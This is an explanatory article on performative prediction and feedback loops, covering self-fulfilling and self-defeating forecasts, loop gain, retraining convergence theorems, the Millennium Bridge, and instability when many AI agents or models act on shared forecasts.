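# Feedback loops when many AI agents act on forecasts that their own actions shape

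## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecast feedback occurs when people or machines act on a forecast and thereby change the outcome it described. It affects forecasts of prices, traffic, election results and bank solvency because, unlike the weather, these depend on what people do, and what people do depends partly on what they expect. Economists and sociologists have argued about the problem since the 1920s. Machine learning researchers began studying it much later as performative prediction, which is prediction where deploying the predictor changes the data. Economists who study crashes use the term endogenous risk for risk that comes from the reactions of those inside a system rather than from outside shocks. Both theories apply to AI agents, which are programs built around a trained model that take actions, such as trading shares or routing vehicles, without waiting for a person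 to approve each one. Many such agents can act on forecasts of the same outcome at the same time.

Suppose a trading agent reads the price of a share every minute and sells some shares after any fall, because it forecasts that the fall will continue. Bad news lowers the price by $1, and the agent's selling lowers it by another cent. A minute later, the agent responds to the cent it caused with a further sale, too small for anyone to notice. If the market instead has 50 identical copies of the agent, their sales after the first $1 fall lower the price by another 50 cents, their response to that lowers it by 25 cents, and so on until the price is down $2. With 110 copies, the $1 fall causes a further fall of $1.10, which causes one of $1.21, and the selling grows until the agents run out of shares or somebody halts the trading.

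These agents would also look like good forecasters, since they forecast a fall and the price fell. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable about the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until its depositors heard a rumor that it was insolvent. They queued to withdraw their money, the queue alarmed others, and the withdrawals made the bank insolvent. Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for forecasts that start out false and come true because people believe them. Later writers use it for any forecast that helps make itself true. Merton also saw that such forecasts make it hard to judge forecasters by their record, because the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the start.

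Traffic forecasts can instead defeat themselves. If a navigation service forecasts a jam on one road, drivers avoid the road and the jam may never form. If it forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it up, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out. Merton mentioned such "suicidal" prophecies in a footnote but did not pursue them. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers choosing a road are hermits.

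### The early debate

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, thought that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. He wrote in a 1928 book that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Moriarty can work out whatever move Holmes settles on, which gives Holmes a reason to change it, but Moriarty can work out that change too, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought that adding more people would make the problem worse.

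Merton's bank is a counterexample to the strong version of this claim, because depositors' reactions made the forecast come true. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a more general reply for prices, and Herbert Simon gave one for election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else hears, from a public one, which can change events. They asked whether a public prediction could allow for its own effect and still be right.

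A forecast that changes the outcome can still be accurate. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that every point above 50 in a published poll costs the candidate half a point because supporters stay at home. Publishing 60% then produces a result of 55%, but publishing 56.7% produces 56.7%. If R(P) is the outcome when a forecaster publishes P, the forecast is accurate when R(P) = P. The 1954 papers proved that such a P exists whenever the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. If R is drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome.

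Palacio-Vera objects that the proof requires the forecaster to know R in full, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and the forecaster may never find that out. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) restates this result as holding for most self-defeating predictions. Even where a correct forecast exists, forecasters who revise after each miss may never reach it. Palacio-Vera cites a 1964 study by Rothschild of a farm commodity whose price swings from season to season. With perfect public forecasts and a market that was stable to begin with, the swings died away, but with imperfect forecasts the price never reached equilibrium.

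### Loop gain

Whether repeated forecasting settles depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks each time it passes once around the feedback loop. Let x(t) be the distance of the outcome from its ordinary level in round t. The agents forecast from x(t) and act, and the next outcome is

x(t+1) = a + g·x(t)

where a is a push from outside that stays in place, such as bad news about a company, and g is the loop gain. In the invented market each agent contributed 0.01 to g, so 50 agents made 0.5 and 110 made 1.1. Feedback is positive when g is above zero and negative when it is below, as with drivers who avoid a road because it was busy yesterday.

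Applying the rule repeatedly from x = 0 gives a, then a(1 + g), then a(1 + g + g²). Multiplying the infinite sum S = 1 + g + g² + … by g removes only its first term, so S − gS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − g). This works only when g is between −1 and 1, because otherwise the terms don't shrink to zero. A lasting push of size a then ends up as a/(1 − g). The table uses a = 100, which can represent a 100-cent drop in a share price or 100 extra cars a day diverted onto a road by roadworks elsewhere.

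| Loop gain g | Outcome in rounds 1 to 5 | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 150, 175, 187.5, 193.8 | Settles at 200, twice the push |
| 1.1 | 100, 210, 331, 464.1, 610.5 | Runs away in one direction |
| −0.5 | 100, 50, 75, 62.5, 68.8 | Settles at 66.7, two thirds of the push |
| −1.2 | 100, −20, 124, −48.8, 158.6 | Swings ever wider |

Positive feedback does not always grow without limit. It doubles the initial push at g = 0.5, but multiplies it by 10 at g = 0.9 and by 100 at g = 0.99. Negative feedback can also be unstable. At g = −1.2, drivers overreact to every count, so the road is crowded one day and half empty the next. A correct forecast still exists at 100/2.2, or about 45 extra cars. If the service announced 45 every day, 45 would come. But if it bases each day's forecast on the previous day's count, its forecasts move further from 45 every time. The 1954 theorem guarantees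 that a correct forecast exists, but not that the service will reach it.

Unlike a lasting push, a push that lasts only one round fades when g is between −1 and 1. Its effect shrinks as g, g², g³ and so on, and the outcome returns to where it was. When g is exactly 1, the effect of a one-round push never fades, and a lasting push of 100 adds another 100 every round.

Real responses are rarely linear, so g usually describes only small movements around an equilibrium, and it can change as the movements grow. Any runaway movement eventually stops, at the latest when sellers have nothing left to sell.

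### Acting on moved inputs, and training on them

The trading agents in the invented market applied the same rule throughout, to inputs that changed partly because of their own sales. This is an action loop. *Endogenous Risk*, a set of teaching slides by the economist Jon Danielsson (2024), works through an example with a bank. The bank owns 100 units of an asset priced at $10 and owes $800, which leaves $200 of its own money, or equity. Its rule is to hold assets worth five times its equity. If the price falls to $9, the assets are worth $900 and the debt is still $800, so the equity halves to $100. The rule now permits only $500 of assets, so the bank has to sell $400 worth, about 44 units.

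Danielsson assumes that each unit the bank sells lowers the price by 0.1%. Without this effect, the bank would stop after selling 44 units. Instead, that sale lowers the price to $8.60, which cuts the bank's equity again and forces further sales that lower the price by about nine cents and then about two. The price settles at $8.49, with the bank holding 43 units. An outside shock of $1 has become a fall of $1.51, though no one has retrained or adjusted anything. The loop gain is well below 1 in this example, but a bigger bank, or several banks with the same rule, would raise it.

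In a retraining loop, the model itself changes, because developers fit each new version to data that earlier versions helped produce. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. Hardt writes the next prediction as αf* + βf(t), where αf* is the part of the watch time that does not depend on the model, such as time people spend because the video is good, f(t) is the current prediction, and β is the strength of the model's influence. This is the recursion above, with αf* as the push and β as the loop gain.

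Suppose people would watch a video for four minutes on its quality alone, and each minute the model predicts adds β = 0.5 minutes because the video gets shown more. If the model predicts four minutes, people watch for six. The retrained model predicts six, and people watch for seven. The predictions approach eight minutes, where the model is exactly right, although half of that time comes from its own promotion of the video. If β were 1, every round of retraining would add four minutes to the prediction, without limit.

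The two loops can run in the same system at very different speeds. A firm's trading agents might react to one another within seconds, while the firm trains a new version every few months on price records that include the sell-offs earlier versions caused. Each loop has its own gain, so a low gain in the fast loop is not evidence that the slow loop's gain is also low.

### The Millennium Bridge

The standard example of an action loop among many agents comes from engineering. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) begins its account of financial crashes with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames. Within moments of opening on 10 June 2000, it was swaying from side to side so hard that some people clung to the rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes a bridge slightly to the left and then to the right, about once a second. Danielsson and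 Shin put the chance that a thousand walkers all fall into step at "close to one". The chance would be practically zero if they walked independently, and their pushes would cancel, but they all react to the bridge's movement. When a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further and makes everyone shift again.

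Danielsson and Shin compare traders to the walkers and prices to the bridge. In their view, endogenous risk appears wherever individuals react to surroundings that their actions also change. They add that the bridge had a threshold, since in later tests its movement grew only slightly until 156 people were walking and then sharply with ten more. According to an LSE article, the bridge looked most stable with 155 people on it, just before the wobble.

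Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) correct the physics in this story. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, they conclude that walking in step is a result of the wobble and not its cause. They reviewed reports from about 30 bridges and found scant evidence that walkers had fallen into step. The most definitive study estimated that 20% of the crowd walked in time with its bridge. When two walkers push sideways with equal force in opposite directions, their pushes cancel. If the bridge then moves left, the angles of their legs change, which weakens one push and strengthens the other, so the net force points on average in the direction the bridge is already moving. Each walker therefore slightly reduces the bridge's damping, its tendency to come to rest. If the bridge has damping c₀ and each of N walkers adds an average of σ, which is negative,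 the total damping is c₀ + Nσ, and it reaches zero when N = −c₀/σ. The invented market has a similar threshold at 100 agents, where contributions of 0.01 each add up to a loop gain of 1.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, advise regulators to keep the pedestrians from acting in lockstep. But on the corrected account, breaking step would not have steadied the bridge. It needed fewer people or more damping, and the engineers chose damping. This suggests that having AI agents act at different times offers little protection if, on average, they all push the outcome the way it is already going.

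The comparison with AI agents is limited in several ways. The bridge's engineers report in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that the wobble limited itself, because people who could no longer walk properly held on to the balustrades, and the movement died down when the crowd thinned or stopped. A selling program can continue for as long as it has something to sell. Walkers also all added to the motion on average, whereas some agents in a market buy when the price falls, which reduces the gain. The engineers could close the bridge, bring in 100 people, measure the push per walker and calculate how many dampers to fit (they settled on 37). No one can empty a market for a test like that, and the measurement would soon be out of date, because developers replace the models inside AI agents every few months, while the way people balance on a moving floor stays the same from year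 to year. The bridge also had only an action loop, since its walkers made no forecasts and were not retrained on records of earlier wobbles.

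## When retraining on self-influenced data settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) works out when a retraining loop settles, for a single developer who retrains after every deployment. Most machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, so a model that fits well today should fit well tomorrow. In the paper's setting, a new model can be out of date as soon as people start acting on it.

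Training a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which the theory writes together as θ. In the simplest case θ is one number, such as a price forecast. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that the world produces once the developer deploys θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model does on a data point z, for instance by squaring the forecast error. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

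θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t))

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The gap between two sets of data is measured by the earth mover's distance. If each set were a pile of earth, this would be the average distance someone would have to carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. If raising a forecast by 1 raises every outcome by 0.5, then ε is 0.5. When ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data and the problem is ordinary prediction.

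This theory assumes that D never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fits markets poorly, because traders who remember the last crash can respond differently to the same model.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the two can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

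Suppose that when the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. A forecast of 75% makes the true probability 75%, so the forecast is exactly right and retraining doesn't change it. Its average squared error is still 0.1875 because the outcome of each toss is uncertain. A forecast of 83.3% makes the true probability 76.7%, so it is almost seven points too high. Yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

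Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower the loss, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the present data better, and steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. On the data from the stable model, the 83.3% forecast has an error of 0.1944, which is higher than the 75% forecast's error. It has the lower error only after deployment, when it steers the data. Retraining compares models on existing data, so it misses gains from steering.

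### The convergence theorem

The theorem needs two conditions on the loss. The first, strong convexity, means that the loss plotted against the parameters is shaped like a bowl whose slope grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom. A larger γ means a steeper bowl, so a change in the data moves the best model less. The second, smoothness, means that the slope changes by at most β when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.

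If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ, whatever model the developer started with. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. Mathematicians call this convergence linear, although the distance shrinks exponentially, as in 100, 50, 25.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Let θ and φ be any two models a distance d apart. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ is deployed, and define G(φ) the same way.

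1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data from θ and the data from φ are at most εd apart.
2. G(φ) is the best fit to the data from φ, so it sits at the bottom of the bowl for those data, where the slope is zero. Replacing those data with the data from θ changes the slope at G(φ) by at most β times εd.
3. The bottom of the bowl for the data from θ is at G(θ). If G(φ) is a distance r from it, strong convexity makes the slope at G(φ) at least γr.
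4. The slope is therefore at least γr and at most βεd, so r is at most (εβ/γ)d.

Retraining thus brings any two models closer together by a fixed factor. Since this includes each version and its successor, the updates keep shrinking, and the versions converge on a model that retraining does not change. Only one such model can exist, because retraining would bring any two closer together and so change at least one of them.

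Suppose a share would rise by an average of a = 10 cents a week if nobody forecast its price. People who see a forecast buy or sell on it, and each cent of forecast rise adds ε cents to the actual rise. If the forecast rise is θ cents, the actual rise therefore averages a + εθ cents. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the ratio is ε, and the best forecast is the mean of the data. Each retraining therefore gives θ' = a + εθ. The table starts from a forecast of no change, and each later version forecasts the share's average change under the previous version.

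| Version | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Actual rise | Forecast, ε = 1.1 | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 21 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 21 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 33.1 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 46.4 | 61.1 |

At ε = 0.5, the forecast error halves with each version and the forecast approaches 20 cents. At ε = 1.1, the error grows by a tenth with each version, even though each one fits its training data perfectly.

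A stable forecast also exists at ε = 1.1. It is a/(1 − ε), or a fall of 100 cents. Selling by people who believe it lowers the price by 110 cents and the share's own rise adds back 10, so the forecast is exactly right. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate this point. The first two updates in the table are 10 and 11 cents, so ε is their ratio, 1.1, and 10/(1 − 1.1) gives −100. The method depends on ε and a staying the same from round to round, and Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if they drift. The forecast is also stable only in the sense that retraining leaves it unchanged if it starts exactly there. If the developer misses it by one cent and then keeps retraining, the miss grows to more than a dollar in 50 rounds.

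### How far the guarantee reaches

Below the threshold, the number of rounds depends heavily on how close the gain is to 1. Cutting the initial error to a thousandth takes 10 rounds at a gain of 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99. At a gain of 0.99, a firm that retrains monthly would need 57 years. Developers instead stop once an update is smaller than some preset amount, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes. That rule is unreliable near the threshold. In the share example with a gain of 0.99, an update of one cent leaves the forecast 99 cents short of its resting point. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that, after the system has settled, the gain also determines whether a model can give valid ranges of uncertainty around its predictions.

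Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss has no curvature. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it produces the data point εθ, and a model's loss is θ times the data point. The best model is always at the end of the range on the opposite side of zero from the data. A model at 0.01 produces slightly positive data, so retraining returns −1, and after that the versions alternate between 1 and −1. This happens for any positive ε, so even a weak influence on the data can keep retraining from settling when the best model is always at one end of the range.

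These conditions guarantee that retraining settles, but a system that falls somewhat short of them may still be stable. The same group simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 real credit records. In the simulation, applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. The group also tried a gentler procedure that takes one small training step per deployment. It too converged for small ε, even though none of the ε values they tried met the condition in the theorem for that procedure.

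The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. With finite samples, the paper's guarantee requires εβ/γ to be below one half, and even then the retrained model only gets close to the stable one and keeps shifting with sampling noise.

### Cut-offs and jumps

Some systems have no stable model. Suppose a road jams when the forecast probability of a jam is at most 1/2, but stays clear when the forecast is higher because drivers avoid it. If the model forecasts 0, the road jams, and retraining on the latest data gives a forecast of 1. Drivers then avoid the road, it stays clear, and retraining gives 0 again. The forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1, and each has the largest possible error.

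No other forecast is stable either. Any forecast up to 1/2 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining moves the forecast to 1, and any forecast above 1/2 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining moves it to 0. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply because the response jumps at 1/2, and the sensitivity condition fails for the same reason. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.501 produce outcomes that differ by 1, and moving the second forecast closer to 0.5 doesn't shrink that difference. A forecast of 1/2 is still performatively optimal. A service that announced it every day without retraining would have a squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 for the service that keeps updating.

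In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue that jumps are common because people often act on a prediction only when it passes a cut-off. Their example is the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using new models trained every year. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to the estimate and labeled the student high risk if the total was below 0.785. A student with an estimate of 0.75 was therefore labeled high risk, while a student with 0.76 was not. The department advised schools to act at once on high-risk students and to look at moderate-risk students afterwards.

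Two students with almost the same estimate could thus get different amounts of help. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared 1,888 students close to the line and estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have done nothing. Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin work as an empirical demonstration of a jump, but the result is too uncertain to show one. One reason for a weak effect may be that schools knew which students to look at first but not how to help them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), they had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students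 received.

Even a large jump for students at the line would not have made Wisconsin's models alternate like the road forecasts. A slight change in the model moves only the few students near the line across it, and the others are treated as before. If estimates are spread smoothly over many students, the data as a whole also change smoothly with the model. The loop was also slow, because the department had to wait for students to graduate before it could train on their results. It trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the system had scored only the last three of those five year groups. Full alternation requires everyone to respond to the same forecast at the same cut-off. Trading agents that share a price forecast and a rule for when to sell come much closer to this than schools do.

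### Why finding a stable model can be hard

If the data respond strongly but without jumps, a stable model usually still exists. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved this for any finite sensitivity, provided the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within fixed limits. A developer whose retraining loop diverged might therefore hope to calculate the stable model another way and deploy it directly, as Hardt's method does for the share price.

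Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even one stable model above the threshold is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. An efficient method for finding a stable model in general would therefore make every PPAD problem efficiently solvable, which computer scientists widely believe to be impossible. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player in a game such that no player gains by switching alone. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* concludes that in some games players would take prohibitively long to converge to an equilibrium.

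The problem remains hard even for squared error and a straight-line response like the one in the share example. That example took two lines of arithmetic, but the hard cases have many parameters with limits, such as forecasts that must lie between 0 and 1. At a stable model, each parameter can sit at its lower limit, at its upper limit or somewhere in between, and its position can depend on all the others. Twenty parameters already allow about 3.5 billion combinations. If the developer accepts an error of 0.001 on the paper's measure of stability, hard cases exist at εβ/γ of about 1.07, close to the threshold of 1. Anagnostides and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for ratios above 1, but only when the excess over 1 is tiny compared with the accepted error.

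A second result in the paper matters more to anyone running a live system, because it does not rely on any unproven assumption. Suppose a developer doesn't know the distribution map and can learn about it only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns. In the worst case, the number of deployments needed to find a stable model grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Faster computers would not help, because each trial has to involve real borrowers or real trades.

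Both are worst-case results whose proofs use feedback constructed to be difficult, so the distribution map of a typical lender or trading firm may not be hard to handle. Still, a developer can't assume that they can find a stable model just because one exists. The results also don't rule out looser kinds of stability, and Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the developer randomize among several models.

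### What a stable model can still get wrong

A developer can easily test for performative stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new model, and checking whether it does any better on that data. Testing for optimality is much harder, because the data don't show how other models would do if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

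A stable model can have the highest possible loss. Suppose a trading agent can hold a position x between −1, a bet on a fall, and 1, a bet on a rise. It earns x times the price change, minus a holding cost of x²/2, and its own trading moves the price by 0.75x. The best position for a price change of z is x = z, so each retraining multiplies the position by 0.75, and the agent ends up holding nothing and earning nothing. This setup satisfies every condition of the convergence theorem. But any other position would earn 0.75x² − 0.5x² = 0.25x², which is positive, so retraining has led the agent to the worst position. The performatively optimal agent would buy or sell as much as it could to move the price, for a paper gain of 0.25 that might vanish when it tried to close the position.

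Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the two kinds of model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This bound is reassuring when ε is small. For the trading agent it is 1.5, which is little help because all possible positions lie between −1 and 1.

Low loss does not guarantee a good outcome, because it measures how well the forecasts fit the data, not what happens to people. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that forecast whether a hospital patient will die. A high forecast can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as forecast. Retraining on such records would appear to confirm the model. In their other example, a forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital prompts follow-up care, which prevents the return and makes the forecast look wrong.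 If the developer retrains on that record without noting who received the care, the next version may rate similar patients as low-risk and leave them without the follow-up that worked.

A system can also have more than one stable point. The theorem guarantees a single one only when εβ/γ is below 1. Suppose that when a forecaster publishes an expected share θ of depositors withdrawing their money, the share who actually do so is 3θ² − 2θ³. Depositors ignore a forecast of a few withdrawals but join in once they expect many. The slope of this response reaches 1.5, so the theorem does not apply. Repeated forecasting still settles, but the end point depends on the first forecast. If the first forecast is 40%, withdrawals go to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and then towards zero. If it is 60%, they go to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, and then towards 100%. Both end points are stable and the forecasts become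 perfectly accurate in both cases, but the bank survives only in the first.

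## Several learners and their combined influence

The convergence theorem covers one developer who retrains one model. When several developers forecast the same outcome, each retrains on data that all of them have influenced. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of competing mapping apps that forecast travel times on the same roads. Drivers use the forecasts to choose routes, so the actual travel times depend on all the apps.

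Suppose that n apps forecast how many minutes longer than usual a road will take tomorrow. If no app published a forecast, the delay would be 10 minutes. Each minute of delay that an app forecasts sends some of its users another way, which shortens the actual delay by 0.1 minutes. The delay is then

y = 10 − 0.1 · (sum of the n forecasts)

where a negative y means that the road is faster than usual. Every night, each app retrains on the latest outcome, so all n apps forecast that tomorrow will be like today. The next delay is 10 − 0.1n·y, and the loop gain is −0.1n. The table starts from forecasts of zero.

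| Apps | Loop gain | Delay on days 1 to 5 | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 10, 9, 9.1, 9.09, 9.09 | Settles at 9.09 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | Settles at 6.67 |
| 10 | −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | Alternates forever |
| 12 | −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | Swings ever wider |

One app alone is stable, since each retraining removes 90% of its error. Twelve identical apps together are unstable, although a correct forecast of about 4.55 minutes still exists.

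If the feedback is positive instead, so that y = 10 + 0.1 · (sum of the forecasts), the outcome with twelve agents rises without limit, from 10 to 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4. With five agents, it would settle at 20. This model could describe traders who forecast a price rise and buy on the forecast.

Adding agents raises the gain only if their combined influence increases. If twelve apps shared the users that five apps had before, each would move fewer drivers and the gain would stay at −0.5. Opposite influences also cancel. If twelve agents whose forecasts lengthen the delay joined the twelve whose forecasts shorten it, their effects would sum to zero once all 24 forecast the same number.

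A developer who tests one app by itself will measure an influence of 0.1 and see the forecasts settle within days. Testing it on the real road gives the same 0.1 if the other eleven apps keep their forecasts fixed during the test. A replay of old traffic records shows no influence, because recorded delays can't respond to a new forecast. The gain of −1.2 appears only when all twelve forecasts move together, which no single developer can arrange. A regulator could therefore correctly certify each app as stable and still approve a set of apps that is unstable when used together.

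### A stable point that the agents never reach

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved how badly such a population can behave. In their model, each data point has several features x, such as macroeconomic figures, and an outcome y, such as a price. Agent i's model is a list of weights θᵢ, one per feature, and its forecast is the weighted sum θᵢ·x. The outcome is

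y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − λ₂θ₂ − … − λₙθₙ)·x + noise

Here θ₀ describes how the features would affect the outcome if nobody forecast it, and λᵢ is the influence of agent i. For a hedge fund, λᵢ could represent its capital. The collective influence L is the sum of the λᵢ, or 0.1n for the n apps. The minus signs make the feedback negative, so the more weight the agents give a feature, the less (or more negatively) the outcome depends on it.

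The weights in each model can't be negative and must add up to 1. Agents adjust them by a rule called exponentiated gradient instead of refitting from scratch. In every round, each agent uses the data that everyone's current models have produced to calculate g, the rate at which its squared error would rise if it raised a given weight. It multiplies that weight by exp(−ηg), then rescales all its weights to add up to 1 again. The learning rate η sets how strongly the agents react.

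This system has exactly one performatively stable point, provided that no feature is redundant. Piliouras and Yu prove this by finding a bowl-shaped function of all the agents' weights that reaches its minimum at the stable point. They also prove that this point is performatively optimal, which here means that it has the lowest total error. Unlike the forecaster of the biased coin, these agents would gain nothing by steering the outcome elsewhere.

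For any fixed amount of influence, the agents reach this point if their learning rates are small enough. Very small steps follow a smooth path almost exactly, and the bowl-shaped function keeps falling along that path until the agents reach the bottom. The steps shrink as the agents get close, so the gap between the steps and the smooth path disappears and the agents converge on the point itself. The proof allows any number of features, and agents with different starting models and learning rates. It requires every weight to start above zero and some technical conditions on the stable point.

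If the learning rate is instead fixed and the collective influence grows, the system eventually becomes chaotic in a sense that Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced in 1975. Two starting points form a Li-Yorke pair if their paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but also repeatedly separate by more than some fixed distance. A system is Li-Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points, too many to put in any list, and any two points in the set form a Li-Yorke pair.

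To prove this, Piliouras and Yu give all agents the same starting model and the same learning rate, so that they remain identical forever. They also limit the data to two features that are not too strongly correlated. Since the two weights add up to 1, a single number p, the weight on one of the features, then describes the whole population. Its next value is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(α(p − β)))

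where β is the stable weight and α is proportional to η(1 + L). When p is above β, the exponential is greater than 1 and p falls, and when p is below β, it rises. A large α makes it overshoot. Piliouras and Yu show that once L is large enough, some starting value rises in the first round but is lower than where it began after three rounds. Known theorems imply that such a path guarantees a cycle that repeats every three rounds, and that a cycle of three implies Li-Yorke chaos.

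The level of L above which the system always becomes chaotic is called the carrying capacity. One agent with very large influence can push L above it, and so can many agents with little influence each. As long as each new agent adds to L, adding more of them eventually makes the system chaotic, however cautiously they learn, even though the stable point still exists.

In the simulations, the stable weight was 0.7 and the agents started at 0.2. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, the weight and the squared error were still fluctuating after 100 rounds. The formula gives weights of 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472, 0.965 and 0.340 for the first seven rounds. If the agents start at 0.201, they follow nearly the same path at first, but by round 17 the weight is 0.36 rather than 0.52. Runs with small enough learning rates converged to 0.7. Both the fluctuation and the convergence persisted when the agents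 could only estimate their errors from small random samples.

The loop gain explains these results. It is the factor by which each round multiplies a small deviation from the stable point, and in this example it equals 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). For the chaotic run, it is −2.15. At η = 0.05, the gain falls below −1 when L exceeds about 8.5, and the agents become unstable. Cutting η to 0.01 would bring the gain at L = 14 to 0.37, and the agents would settle, but they would become unstable again once L exceeded about 47.

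A system can be Li-Yorke chaotic and still settle into a regular cycle from almost every starting point, because the definition does not specify how common the scrambled starting points are. The simulated run is therefore better evidence than the theorem for the practical claim that tiny differences grow until prediction is hopeless.

### Stable profiles and Nash equilibria

In the more general approach of Narang and colleagues, each player has its own loss function and data, and every player's model can affect those data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of several banks that use models to approve loans. If one bank becomes stricter, more applicants go to the others, so the other banks' data change even though their models have not.

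Each player has a ratio εβ/γ, as in the single-learner theorem. Narang and colleagues prove that if the squares of these ratios sum to less than 1, there is exactly one stable profile of models, and simultaneous retraining converges to it from any starting point. The square root of the sum is an upper bound on the loop gain.

Developers have to measure the sensitivity ε with all the players moving. If twelve apps each raise their forecast by 1, the profile moves a distance of √12, or 3.46, and the delay changes by 1.2. Each app's ε is therefore 1.2/3.46, or 0.35, and the square root of the sum of twelve such squares is 1.2, which equals the loop gain. A developer who used each app's own influence of 0.1 would get 0.35 for the whole group and wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

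A population can also fail the condition and still settle. The formula gives 2.4 for the 24 agents with opposite influences, but their effects cancel and the delay settles at 10 minutes. The condition covers the worst way the players could move together, and they may not actually move that way.

At a stable profile, no player can do better on the current data. Players may still regret their choices once they understand their own influence, because switching would shift the data and could leave them better off. No player has such a regret at a Nash equilibrium, where switching alone brings no gain even after counting that shift.

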